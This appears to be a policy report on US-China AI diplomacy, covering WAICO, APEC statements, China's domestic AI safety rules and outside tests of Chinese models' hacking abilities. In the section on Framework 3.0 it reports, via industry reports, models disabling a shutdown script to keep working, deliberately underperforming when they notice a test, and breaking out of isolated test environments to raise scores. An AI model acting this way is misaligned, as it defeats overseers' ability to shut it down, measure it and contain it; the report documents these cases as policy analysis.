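Beijing does not appear to have explained why it did not sign the Seoul text. It may have objected to the text being more specific than the Bletchley one, since it also stopped endorsing the military AI summits' texts once they became more specific. Leaders of ten countries and the EU had also issued the summit's main declaration without China the day before, and Chinese officials may not have wanted to sign the lesser document. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the voluntary safety commitments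 that companies made in Seoul, and it is unlikely to have done so against its government's wishes.

The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul leaders' session. Its members (Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) first met in San Francisco in November 2024 to compare methods for testing models. They have since renamed the network, dropping the word "safety". China is not known to have been invited or to have asked for an invitation. It also had no obvious institute to send. In February 2025 several leading Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, largely to represent China in discussions of this kind. That removed one practical obstacle, but the members would still have to decide whether to share testing methods with a rival.

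The other groups were even less open to China. It took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention, which ties AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China is not a member of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies that runs the Global Partnership on AI. Through Pax Silica, the United States and its partners aim to make their supplies of chips and minerals less dependent on China, so inviting China would have worked against that aim.

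An American official who tells Congress that China "refuses to join" international work on AI safety can therefore cite Seoul as evidence, but not China's absence from the network. If the network's members wanted to know whether China would take part in joint testing, they could invite it to observe one exercise.

### From principles to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The initiative lists principles, including tests graded by risk and a promise to keep AI under human control. It asks countries that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that use it. It supports discussing a new international body at the UN, and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions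 and export controls.

The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before China announced the Initiative. Chinese officials must have drafted it earlier than that, but it was partly a response to the first controls, which were already a year old. It was also a way for China to present its position before Britain hosted the Bletchley summit two weeks later.

The second, more practical proposal was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. The English text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". Its 13 points include computing infrastructure, data, energy use and technical standards. In the point on safety, China proposes shared testing systems and ways to exchange information about threats and respond to emergencies.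 An official working on the incident channel could cite that passage to show that Beijing had endorsed the general idea fourteen months before the two governments announced a channel.

The White House had published its AI action plan three days earlier. Under the plan, American agencies were to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and export complete American AI systems to allies. Each government was therefore offering other countries its own package of technology and rules in the same week.

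Li also proposed WAICO in his Shanghai speech, and Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the government was still "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July. At the opening of the Shanghai conference the next day, Xi called the new body an answer to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

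### What WAICO would do

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The fullest English description is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. It describes a Council that makes decisions, admits observers and sets up working groups, and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. Any state may join WAICO.

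WAICO has three priorities. It would help poorer countries use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It would match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage them to build open-source software together. It would also support the UN's work on AI. The agreement includes safe and trustworthy AI among its aims, but none of the three priorities involves testing models or reporting incidents.

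A health ministry that wanted software to read X-rays could probably find a supplier through WAICO, quite possibly a Chinese one. The Shanghai conference was already partly a trade fair. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that visitors recorded intended purchases of 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion. China also offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

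Twenty-eight countries signed with China on 16 July, and eight more joined within weeks. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 "founding" members, a label it also gives to countries that signed later.

| Region | Members in August 2026 |
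|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
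| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Their national population figures add up to about two-fifths of the world total, and China accounts for more than 40 per cent of their combined population.

India is missing from the August list, although it belongs with China to the BRICS group of large developing economies. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing. The two Gulf states have been buying large numbers of American chips. They may not want to annoy Washington, but that is a guess.

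WAICO members can also belong to Western groups. Kenya is in the network of safety institutes, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in the Global Partnership on AI. Free training and cheap software are reason enough for many of these governments to sign, so their membership is weak evidence that they share Beijing's views on how the world should govern AI.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify it. Guo described the organisation as still in preparation and promised to work towards getting it running, according to Xinhua. In August, it had been settling its leadership and governance. WAICO had a treaty and a headquarters city in late 2026, but there is no sign that it had begun work.

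Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out that WAICO operates outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's argument that the UN should be the main forum. Beijing says WAICO will support the UN, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres helped its case by attending the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. The Council's voting rules and the sources of its budget would show how much control a handful of countries or companies have over WAICO itself.

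### China as APEC host

APEC, whose 21 members include both countries, gave China a chance in 2026 to put its ideas into a text that the United States would also have to accept. Li Lecheng, China's industry minister, chaired the ministerial meeting in Chengdu on 23 July that produced APEC's *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026). The next day China hosted a forum on the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All", and APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) encouraged members to share experience of responsible development.

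China wanted the leaders to adopt something similar in Shenzhen in November. Its proposed text called for safe and trusted AI and for wider use of AI in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He said they had discussed its safe deployment and, for the first time, the role of data in its growth.

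The leaders' statement on technology is much less ambitious. In APEC's *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), the leaders promise training, better digital access and protection for workers' rights. The statement has nothing on AI safety, and AI appears only in the title of an earlier APEC programme. Elsewhere the leaders write "digital and emerging technologies".

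If this statement grew out of China's proposal, as the shared references to health care, education and energy suggest, then the part about safety was dropped. APEC works by consensus, so any member could have forced its removal. The United States had the most obvious motive, since it has been resisting international texts that govern AI. The clumsy wording may also have a simpler cause, since "emerging technologies" would have let the leaders avoid choosing between "AI", which the ministers used freely in July, and "super intelligence", which the White House began using in September.

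In the English text of his speech to the APEC leaders, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked for an open ecosystem and broad use of AI across industry. He also announced $20 million for APEC cooperation in general. His passage on AI did not mention human control or dangerous models, although he raised both safety risks and human control with Trump in the same city on the same day. It was reasonable for Xi to speak mainly about growth to the region and about risk to the other leading AI power, but anyone who quotes only one of the two speeches will misjudge what China is asking for.

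### Ideas that recur in Chinese texts

All the Chinese texts share a translation problem because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An English reader may take a Chinese promise of "safe" AI to mean a model that stays under its operators' control, but *anquan* also covers protection from hackers and from content that threatens the Communist Party. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, have agreed to balance "development and security" in AI rules, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Because the word is ambiguous, negotiators who want to discuss accidents should specify which ones they mean.

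Chinese texts usually call for the UN to be the main forum. Every state has a vote in the General Assembly, where China can often count on support from developing countries. Biden's diplomats were also willing to use the UN, as the 2024 resolutions show. Trump's diplomats have opposed the UN's work on AI, even when that work only summarises research. This is now the sharpest disagreement between the two governments over where AI rules should come from. An official proposing a joint text is likely to save time by leaving out the UN.

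Beijing also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and should have an equal say in its rules. Nobody in Washington openly argues for unequal rights, but American officials think they are entitled to decide who may buy American chips, while Chinese officials present a refusal to sell as a denial of the right to develop. Other governments have adopted this argument. Roytburg reported that Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

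China opposes exclusive groups because of the same grievance. Its targets include Pax Silica and the chip controls that several American allies have adopted. Xi asked APEC for a "nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation", and SESEC lists nearly the same phrase among WAICO's aims. But China also belongs to selective groups, including BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so it seems to object mainly to groups that withhold technology from it.

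The two governments are closer on helping developing countries with AI. The Biden administration promised money and computing power for this in 2024. The Trump administration prefers to sell these countries American technology, and has set up a programme to export chips, models and software as a package. China also expects to sell its technology. A US-China text on training people in developing countries could probably pass, as the Chinese resolution did, but each side would use its own products to carry it out.

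China and the United States are closer on sovereignty than either admits. In the 2023 Initiative, China asked suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. In China, those laws include censorship rules that American companies would have trouble following at home. The principle also protects a government's laboratories from outside inspection, and Kratsios's rejection of global governance protects American laboratories in much the same way. This shared view makes modest promises between the two governments easier, because neither will ask for inspections, but it rules out most stronger promises.

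Human control is the idea most likely to appear in a joint text, because both presidents already use that phrase or a similar one. The 2023 Initiative calls for human control and also demands that people be able to audit and trace AI systems. Engineers could test for both of these properties, so they may be a better place to start than another general statement about control.

### What China wants from all this

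Some specialists think China's interest in shared safety rules is sincere. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, argued in *Time* in 2025 that China takes the subject seriously and that the United States should too. The Bletchley signature and the passage on emergencies in the 2025 Action Plan support this view. WAICO is harder to reconcile with it, because a government mainly worried about dangerous models would probably have given its new organisation some work on them.

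Another view is that China wants to write the rules and win over developing countries. Caixin Global connects WAICO with Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing arrangements, and compares it to the Belt and Road. Most members have limited AI capabilities, and SESEC leaves open whether they will simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Roytburg describes a coalition that helps Beijing look like the responsible power. WAICO's priorities and membership fit this view better than the others.

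The third explanation is export controls. Roytburg reports that looser chip rules were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September, and Chinese texts have repeatedly complained about the controls since 2023. A commentary summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO and the American controls as rival paths for the world. But the hope of relief from controls can't explain everything. China signed at Bletchley even though the text didn't mention them. Xi also asked Trump for closer work on AI risks three days after Washington tightened the rules on 16 November 2026. That request is only modest evidence of other motives, because he may have hoped that a friendly tone would bring relief later.

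The motives are compatible, and China probably has all three. Different offices may have different motives. A science ministry official can worry about losing control of AI models while a Commerce Ministry official wants chips. An American negotiator needs to know which motive would win if China had to choose, but there are few recorded cases of it having to do so. The table shows what each motive would lead us to expect from China in four situations that could arise soon. These are predictions, not reports of Chinese policy.

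| Situation | If shared safety rules matter most | If influence over rules matters most | If export controls matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO chooses its first projects | Testing or incident reports that also cover Chinese developers | Training and standards built on Chinese products | Statements against technology restrictions |
| The network of safety institutes invites China to a joint test | It accepts while the controls remain | It asks to hold the test at the UN or in WAICO | It asks for chips first |
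| Washington loosens chip rules substantially | Chinese safety proposals continue | Proposals continue, mostly to developing countries | Interest in the talks fades |
| Others offer a specific safety text | China signs with few changes | China offers a rival text | China asks for a sentence on restrictions |

A single result could mislead. For instance, China might turn down a joint test because its security services distrust the software, even if its diplomats wanted to take part. Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip partly matched the third situation, but it settled little because China kept complaining about restrictions while the US still restricted better chips.

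The invitation to a joint test would be the easiest of the four to try. The network could choose an openly published model and a harmless subject, so nobody would have to reveal anything about an unreleased system. If China accepted, it would be submitting to a procedure it did not write, in a group it did not found, without any promise of chips. On civilian AI, it has so far done this only by signing general declarations.

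## Checking China's statements against its rules and practice at home

A promise made abroad is easier to believe when the government already requires, funds or measures the same thing at home. By that test, China's statements about the misuse of AI for hacking have some support, because a state think tank measures the problem and at least one company has held back a model because of it. Its statements about keeping AI under human control have less support. No known Chinese rule requires developers to check before release whether a model could escape its operators or help someone make a biological weapon.

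An enforced requirement is the best of the three kinds of evidence, because companies face penalties for breaking it. Spending shows that an office preferred this work to other uses of its money. Measuring a danger is weaker evidence of intent, but a government can't know whether it is keeping a promise about that danger without measuring it.

The relevant risks here are the severe ones, namely loss of control and misuse for biological or cyber attacks. China has strict rules about what chatbots may say, but a chatbot could comply with all of them and still help a hacker break into a hospital's computer systems.

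### Which rules bind

Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Nearly everything China has written about severe risks is at the voluntary end.

| Text | Date | Does it bind? | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Not directly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 and 2.0 | September 2024 and September 2025 | No | Both mention weapons and loss of control |
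| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, but its AI clause adds no duties for developers | In general terms only |
| Rules on AI companions | 2026 | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Yes, including models that deceive their testers |

The 2023 measures have the most effect on companies. A company must assess the security of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and file with the Cyberspace Administration, before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. A technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of questions, and refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse.

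This system is demanding, but much of it concerns politics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Testers can see the effect of the content rules in the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The difference may come partly from censored Chinese training data, but it still suggests that Chinese developers can control a model's behaviour quite precisely when a regulator is going to check it.

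The 2023 measures exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public. A model could hide its abilities from testers, or get out of a laboratory's network, long before its developer files to launch it. The measures apply to services, so it is doubtful whether they cover a company that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to run.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has not filled these gaps. Its AI clause commits the state to support research and better monitor risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers. The same issue covers China's September 2025 emergency-response guidelines for AI, which barely mention the risks of frontier models. This matters to an American official designing the incident channel, because a Chinese duty officer who followed the guidelines would find little about a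 model that had escaped.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through yearly updates of the framework. It has still made binding rules when it wanted to. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the 2026 rules on AI companions and new measures on ethics review from April. Beijing was therefore ready to legislate on AI companions for minors while it left loss of control over AI to guidance. That order is defensible because the harm from companions is already happening, but it shows that officials thought this harm was more urgent than loss of control.

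### The framework of September 2026

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts the framework and works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It published the third version on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes the aim of ensuring that AI always remains under human control, which is almost word for word what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen. Xi's phrase therefore has support in a domestic document, though an advisory one.

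The text also gives specific examples of what losing control could look like. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately performed worse after noticing that they were in a test. For both, it cites industry reports, not its own tests. It adds that some models have broken out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction may go beyond what people can foresee or control.

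Official interest in loss of control has grown quickly. In late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, called it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported. In July 2026 Xi used the term in his speech at the Shanghai conference, his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The *Forum* also expresses doubt that Chinese leaders mean by it what safety researchers abroad mean. By early September the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Since Graylin found little interest in loss of control at Chinese laboratories that summer, officials may now be more interested in it than the companies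 are.

TC260's framework lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply chain safety risk in their own right, alongside faulty chips and software with hidden weaknesses. Americans who want to quote the framework approvingly should be aware of this.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The standard with the 2,000 questions was also formally a recommendation, but officials used it to judge filings, so companies had little choice but to follow it. If the Cyberspace Administration began asking for loss-of-control test results in the same filings, companies would in practice have to follow the framework, even without a new law.

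Days after the launch, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's national radio. In the same report, a researcher at a state institute said China had already built a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang's account is more believable, because an official has little reason to invent a weakness in his own agency's field.

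### Institutions and company pledges

Beijing presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But the American and British institutes are government offices that test models, while CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An official of the state planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it, and its leaders include Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, who are also prominent in the unofficial talks. CnAISDA is therefore a sensible body to invite to talks, but test results would have to come from its members.

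One of those members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done the most relevant work. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing seven frontier risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. Each risk has a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line, at which the developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba stop at a red line. It tested recent Chinese and foreign models against the framework and found that none crossed a red line. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used the British institute's testing software, so engineers from the two countries could compare methods with little preparation.

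In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT. These closely resembled the Seoul company commitments of that May. The other signatories renewed them without DeepSeek at the 2025 Shanghai conference, under CnAISDA's name. AI Frontiers found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

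CAICT is the closest thing China has to a regular tester, and its published work has been uneven. It tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. That result is more credible because a state body was reporting flaws in Chinese products. CAICT has been less open about loss of control. Its safety benchmark included questions on whether models seek power, but its published 2025 results covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up, according to Ding's *ChinAI #343*. Companies can register to be tested in 2026, according to Ding's *ChinAI #351*, so a developer that expects to fail can stay away.

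There are signs that China is building more capacity for AI safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported in spring 2026 that the country's main standards body had set up a working group on AI safety, and that a major state-backed testing institution had expanded its benchmark to cover frontier risks. Little is known about how much money this work receives, so spending, the second kind of evidence, is little help in judging China either way.

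### What tests and ratings have found

The most encouraging example of company practice came in August 2026, when Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The company said the delay was because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. No known rule required the delay, so the company chose to give up an earlier release.

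Two weeks may be enough to warn defenders, but not to make published weights safe. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and can revoke their access, but Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies. TC260 acknowledges in the framework that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. According to a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the framework also names prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, but an advisory text can't be used to punish them.

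American and British government testers examined another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The second used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

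| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average | Not given |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best | Not given |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but its one success shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once somebody gives it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results compare the models' abilities but not their safeguards. CAISI is also not a disinterested party, since it belongs to the department that controls chip exports to China. But Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let Chinese testers check the result. In October,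 Concordia AI's newsletter ran a headline saying that Kimi now "curbs cyber offense", but it is unknown whether the foreign test had anything to do with this.

Concordia AI runs its own monitor, which covers both Chinese and foreign models. The first version followed 15 developers in four areas (cyber, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control) and found that risks had risen sharply in a year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In the second version, launched in July, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Risks can rise even while safeguards improve, because a model's abilities can grow faster than its safeguards. Concordia AI promotes AI safety and helped write the Shanghai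 framework, so it has an interest in people taking the dangers seriously. It also depends on good relations in Beijing, which makes its less flattering results more persuasive.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the widest comparison of companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Grades convert to numbers, with an A equal to 4.0.

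| Company | Overall | Assessing dangerous abilities | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes performance on general safety benchmarks, but all three Chinese companies failed on assessing dangerous abilities. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies focused on what domestic rules cover. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the reviewers called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

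The low grades partly reflect what the index counts. Companies could earn credit for following a European code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, which have little relevance to Chinese companies. They could also earn it by answering the institute's survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Z.ai was the only one of the Chinese companies to answer the survey. To make the grading fairer, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, is also among CnAISDA's leaders. But the institute relied mainly on public evidence and admits that it is hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The evidence also predates Z.ai's delay in August.

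CAISI's other tests are more useful for judging competition than for checking promises. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that test and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The numbers may well be right, but a Chinese official would have good reason to see them as advertising. American security analysts see the models themselves as a threat to the United States, as in *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank paper that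 counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open models.

### The same test for the United States

Washington's newest promises are also voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Neither deadline has passed, so the accord is so far a promise, like China's.

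US federal testing is also incomplete. Classified cyber evaluations began under an executive order of June 2026, but Asia Society describes them as voluntary and contested, with several agencies competing to run them. If an American delegate criticised China for relying on advisory texts, Chinese delegates could reply that the US evaluations are voluntary too.

The United States has binding laws on severe risks, but they are state laws. The Future of Life Institute lists laws in California, New York and Illinois, some not yet in force. California's has already affected what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a governance framework to show how its practices fit the law. The federal government can also act quickly. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of the model's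 release. No comparable public order against a Chinese model for its hacking ability is known.

American companies publish much more about their models' dangerous abilities than Chinese companies do, and outsiders test American models more. But according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. The American advantage is therefore mostly in testing and disclosure, along with some binding state law. It is smaller in what companies have to do when a test goes badly.

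### Which Chinese promises have support at home

| What China has promised or proposed abroad | Evidence at home | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| To guard against cyber misuse | State and private tests; Z.ai's delay; weak safeguards in Kimi K3 | Partly supported |
| To warn others of AI emergencies | Binding deadlines for reporting network incidents; little guidance on frontier models | Partly supported |
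| To test AI according to its risk | Grading principles in Framework 3.0; an official says regular testing is lacking | On paper only |
| To keep AI always under human control | Detailed advisory text; no known duty to test; few published results | Weakly supported |
| To prevent biological misuse | Official warnings; almost no published company tests | Cannot be judged from outside |

American negotiators can most reasonably build on China's promise about cyber misuse. Chinese testers have publicly documented the problem, a Chinese company has accepted a small trade-off to reduce it, and both governments can check progress on models whose weights are public. Support for human control is growing from a low base, and nearly all of it is less than a year old. If Beijing cites Framework 3.0 in the AI Dialogue, American negotiators could fairly ask which Chinese developer has run the tests it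 implies, and what happened to the release when a model failed.

Companies' safeguards against biological misuse are hard to judge, partly because companies have good reason not to publish detailed results, which could help the people they are trying to stop. A company that says little may be doing careful work or none. Outsiders also can't see what regulators ask for in private before a launch, how well laboratories guard unreleased models, or how the armed forces use theirs. Parts of the American system are also hidden, especially the classified evaluations. Each government would have to share some information about these areas before the other could give it credit for its work there.

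## What has helped and what has blocked the talks

The talks went further in 2026 than in the first attempt, even though most of the obstacles that people blame for the first failure remained and some had worsened. The United States still restricted chip sales, the White House had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Trump opposed most rules on AI. The most likely reasons for the progress are that Trump and Xi met often, their trade teams had a truce to protect, and AI models had become good enough at hacking to worry officials. Two attempts are too few to show which of these mattered most.

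### The two attempts compared

The last column is a judgement about whether conditions in 2026 were better or worse for talks than in 2023 and 2024.

| Condition | 2023 to 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' promise to hold talks | Made at Woodside | Made in Beijing | None |
| Leaders' next meetings | One, a year later | Two within about six months, and a third due in December | Better |
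| Officials in charge | Security advisers and diplomats | Trade teams that met regularly | Better |
| Tariffs | Rising | Under a truce | Better |
| Evidence of danger from AI | Mostly forecasts | Hacking tests and real incidents | Better |
| Chip controls | Tightened a month before Woodside | Loosened in January, tightened in November | Mixed |
| Taiwan | China suspended arms control talks over arms sales | Xi raised it with Trump in May and November | Unclear |
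| Accusations of copying | Mostly about trade secrets in general | A White House memo about AI models | Worse |
| American view of AI rules | Favoured some | Opposes most | Worse |

Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods on 14 May 2024, the same day that US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva.

The second attempt looks less impressive when compared with the first at the same stage. In the almost seven months since the Beijing summit, it has produced one confirmed session between officials, as the first attempt had seven months after Woodside. It has also produced two nearly identical texts and an agreement to open an incident channel. This is real progress, but the first attempt did not visibly stall until later in its first year.

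At least four conditions improved together in 2026, and the US president and the AI models had also changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, neither chip controls nor a public accusation of copying always prevents talks, since the 2026 talks began despite both. A promise between leaders is also not enough by itself, since Biden and Xi gave their officials an instruction much like the one Trump and Xi gave.

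The two governments held no AI talks in 2025, although they already had the trade channel and, from October, the truce, so those were not enough either. By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Anthropic had released Mythos, with its unusual hacking abilities, and Trump and Xi were planning several meetings. Those two changes are therefore somewhat more likely to have mattered, but they came within weeks of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

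### Export controls from 2022 to Shenzhen

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The table lists the main changes since then, each with the closest event in time in US-China diplomacy on AI.

| Date | American measure | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls | No talks planned |
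| 17 October 2023 | More chips and tools covered | Woodside, four weeks later |
| 2 December 2024 | More tools and some memory chips covered | Lima, two weeks earlier |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan for chips, and controls on some model weights | Biden leaves office |
| January 2026 | Easier licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips | Beijing summit, four months later |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on remote use of chips abroad | Shenzhen, three days later |

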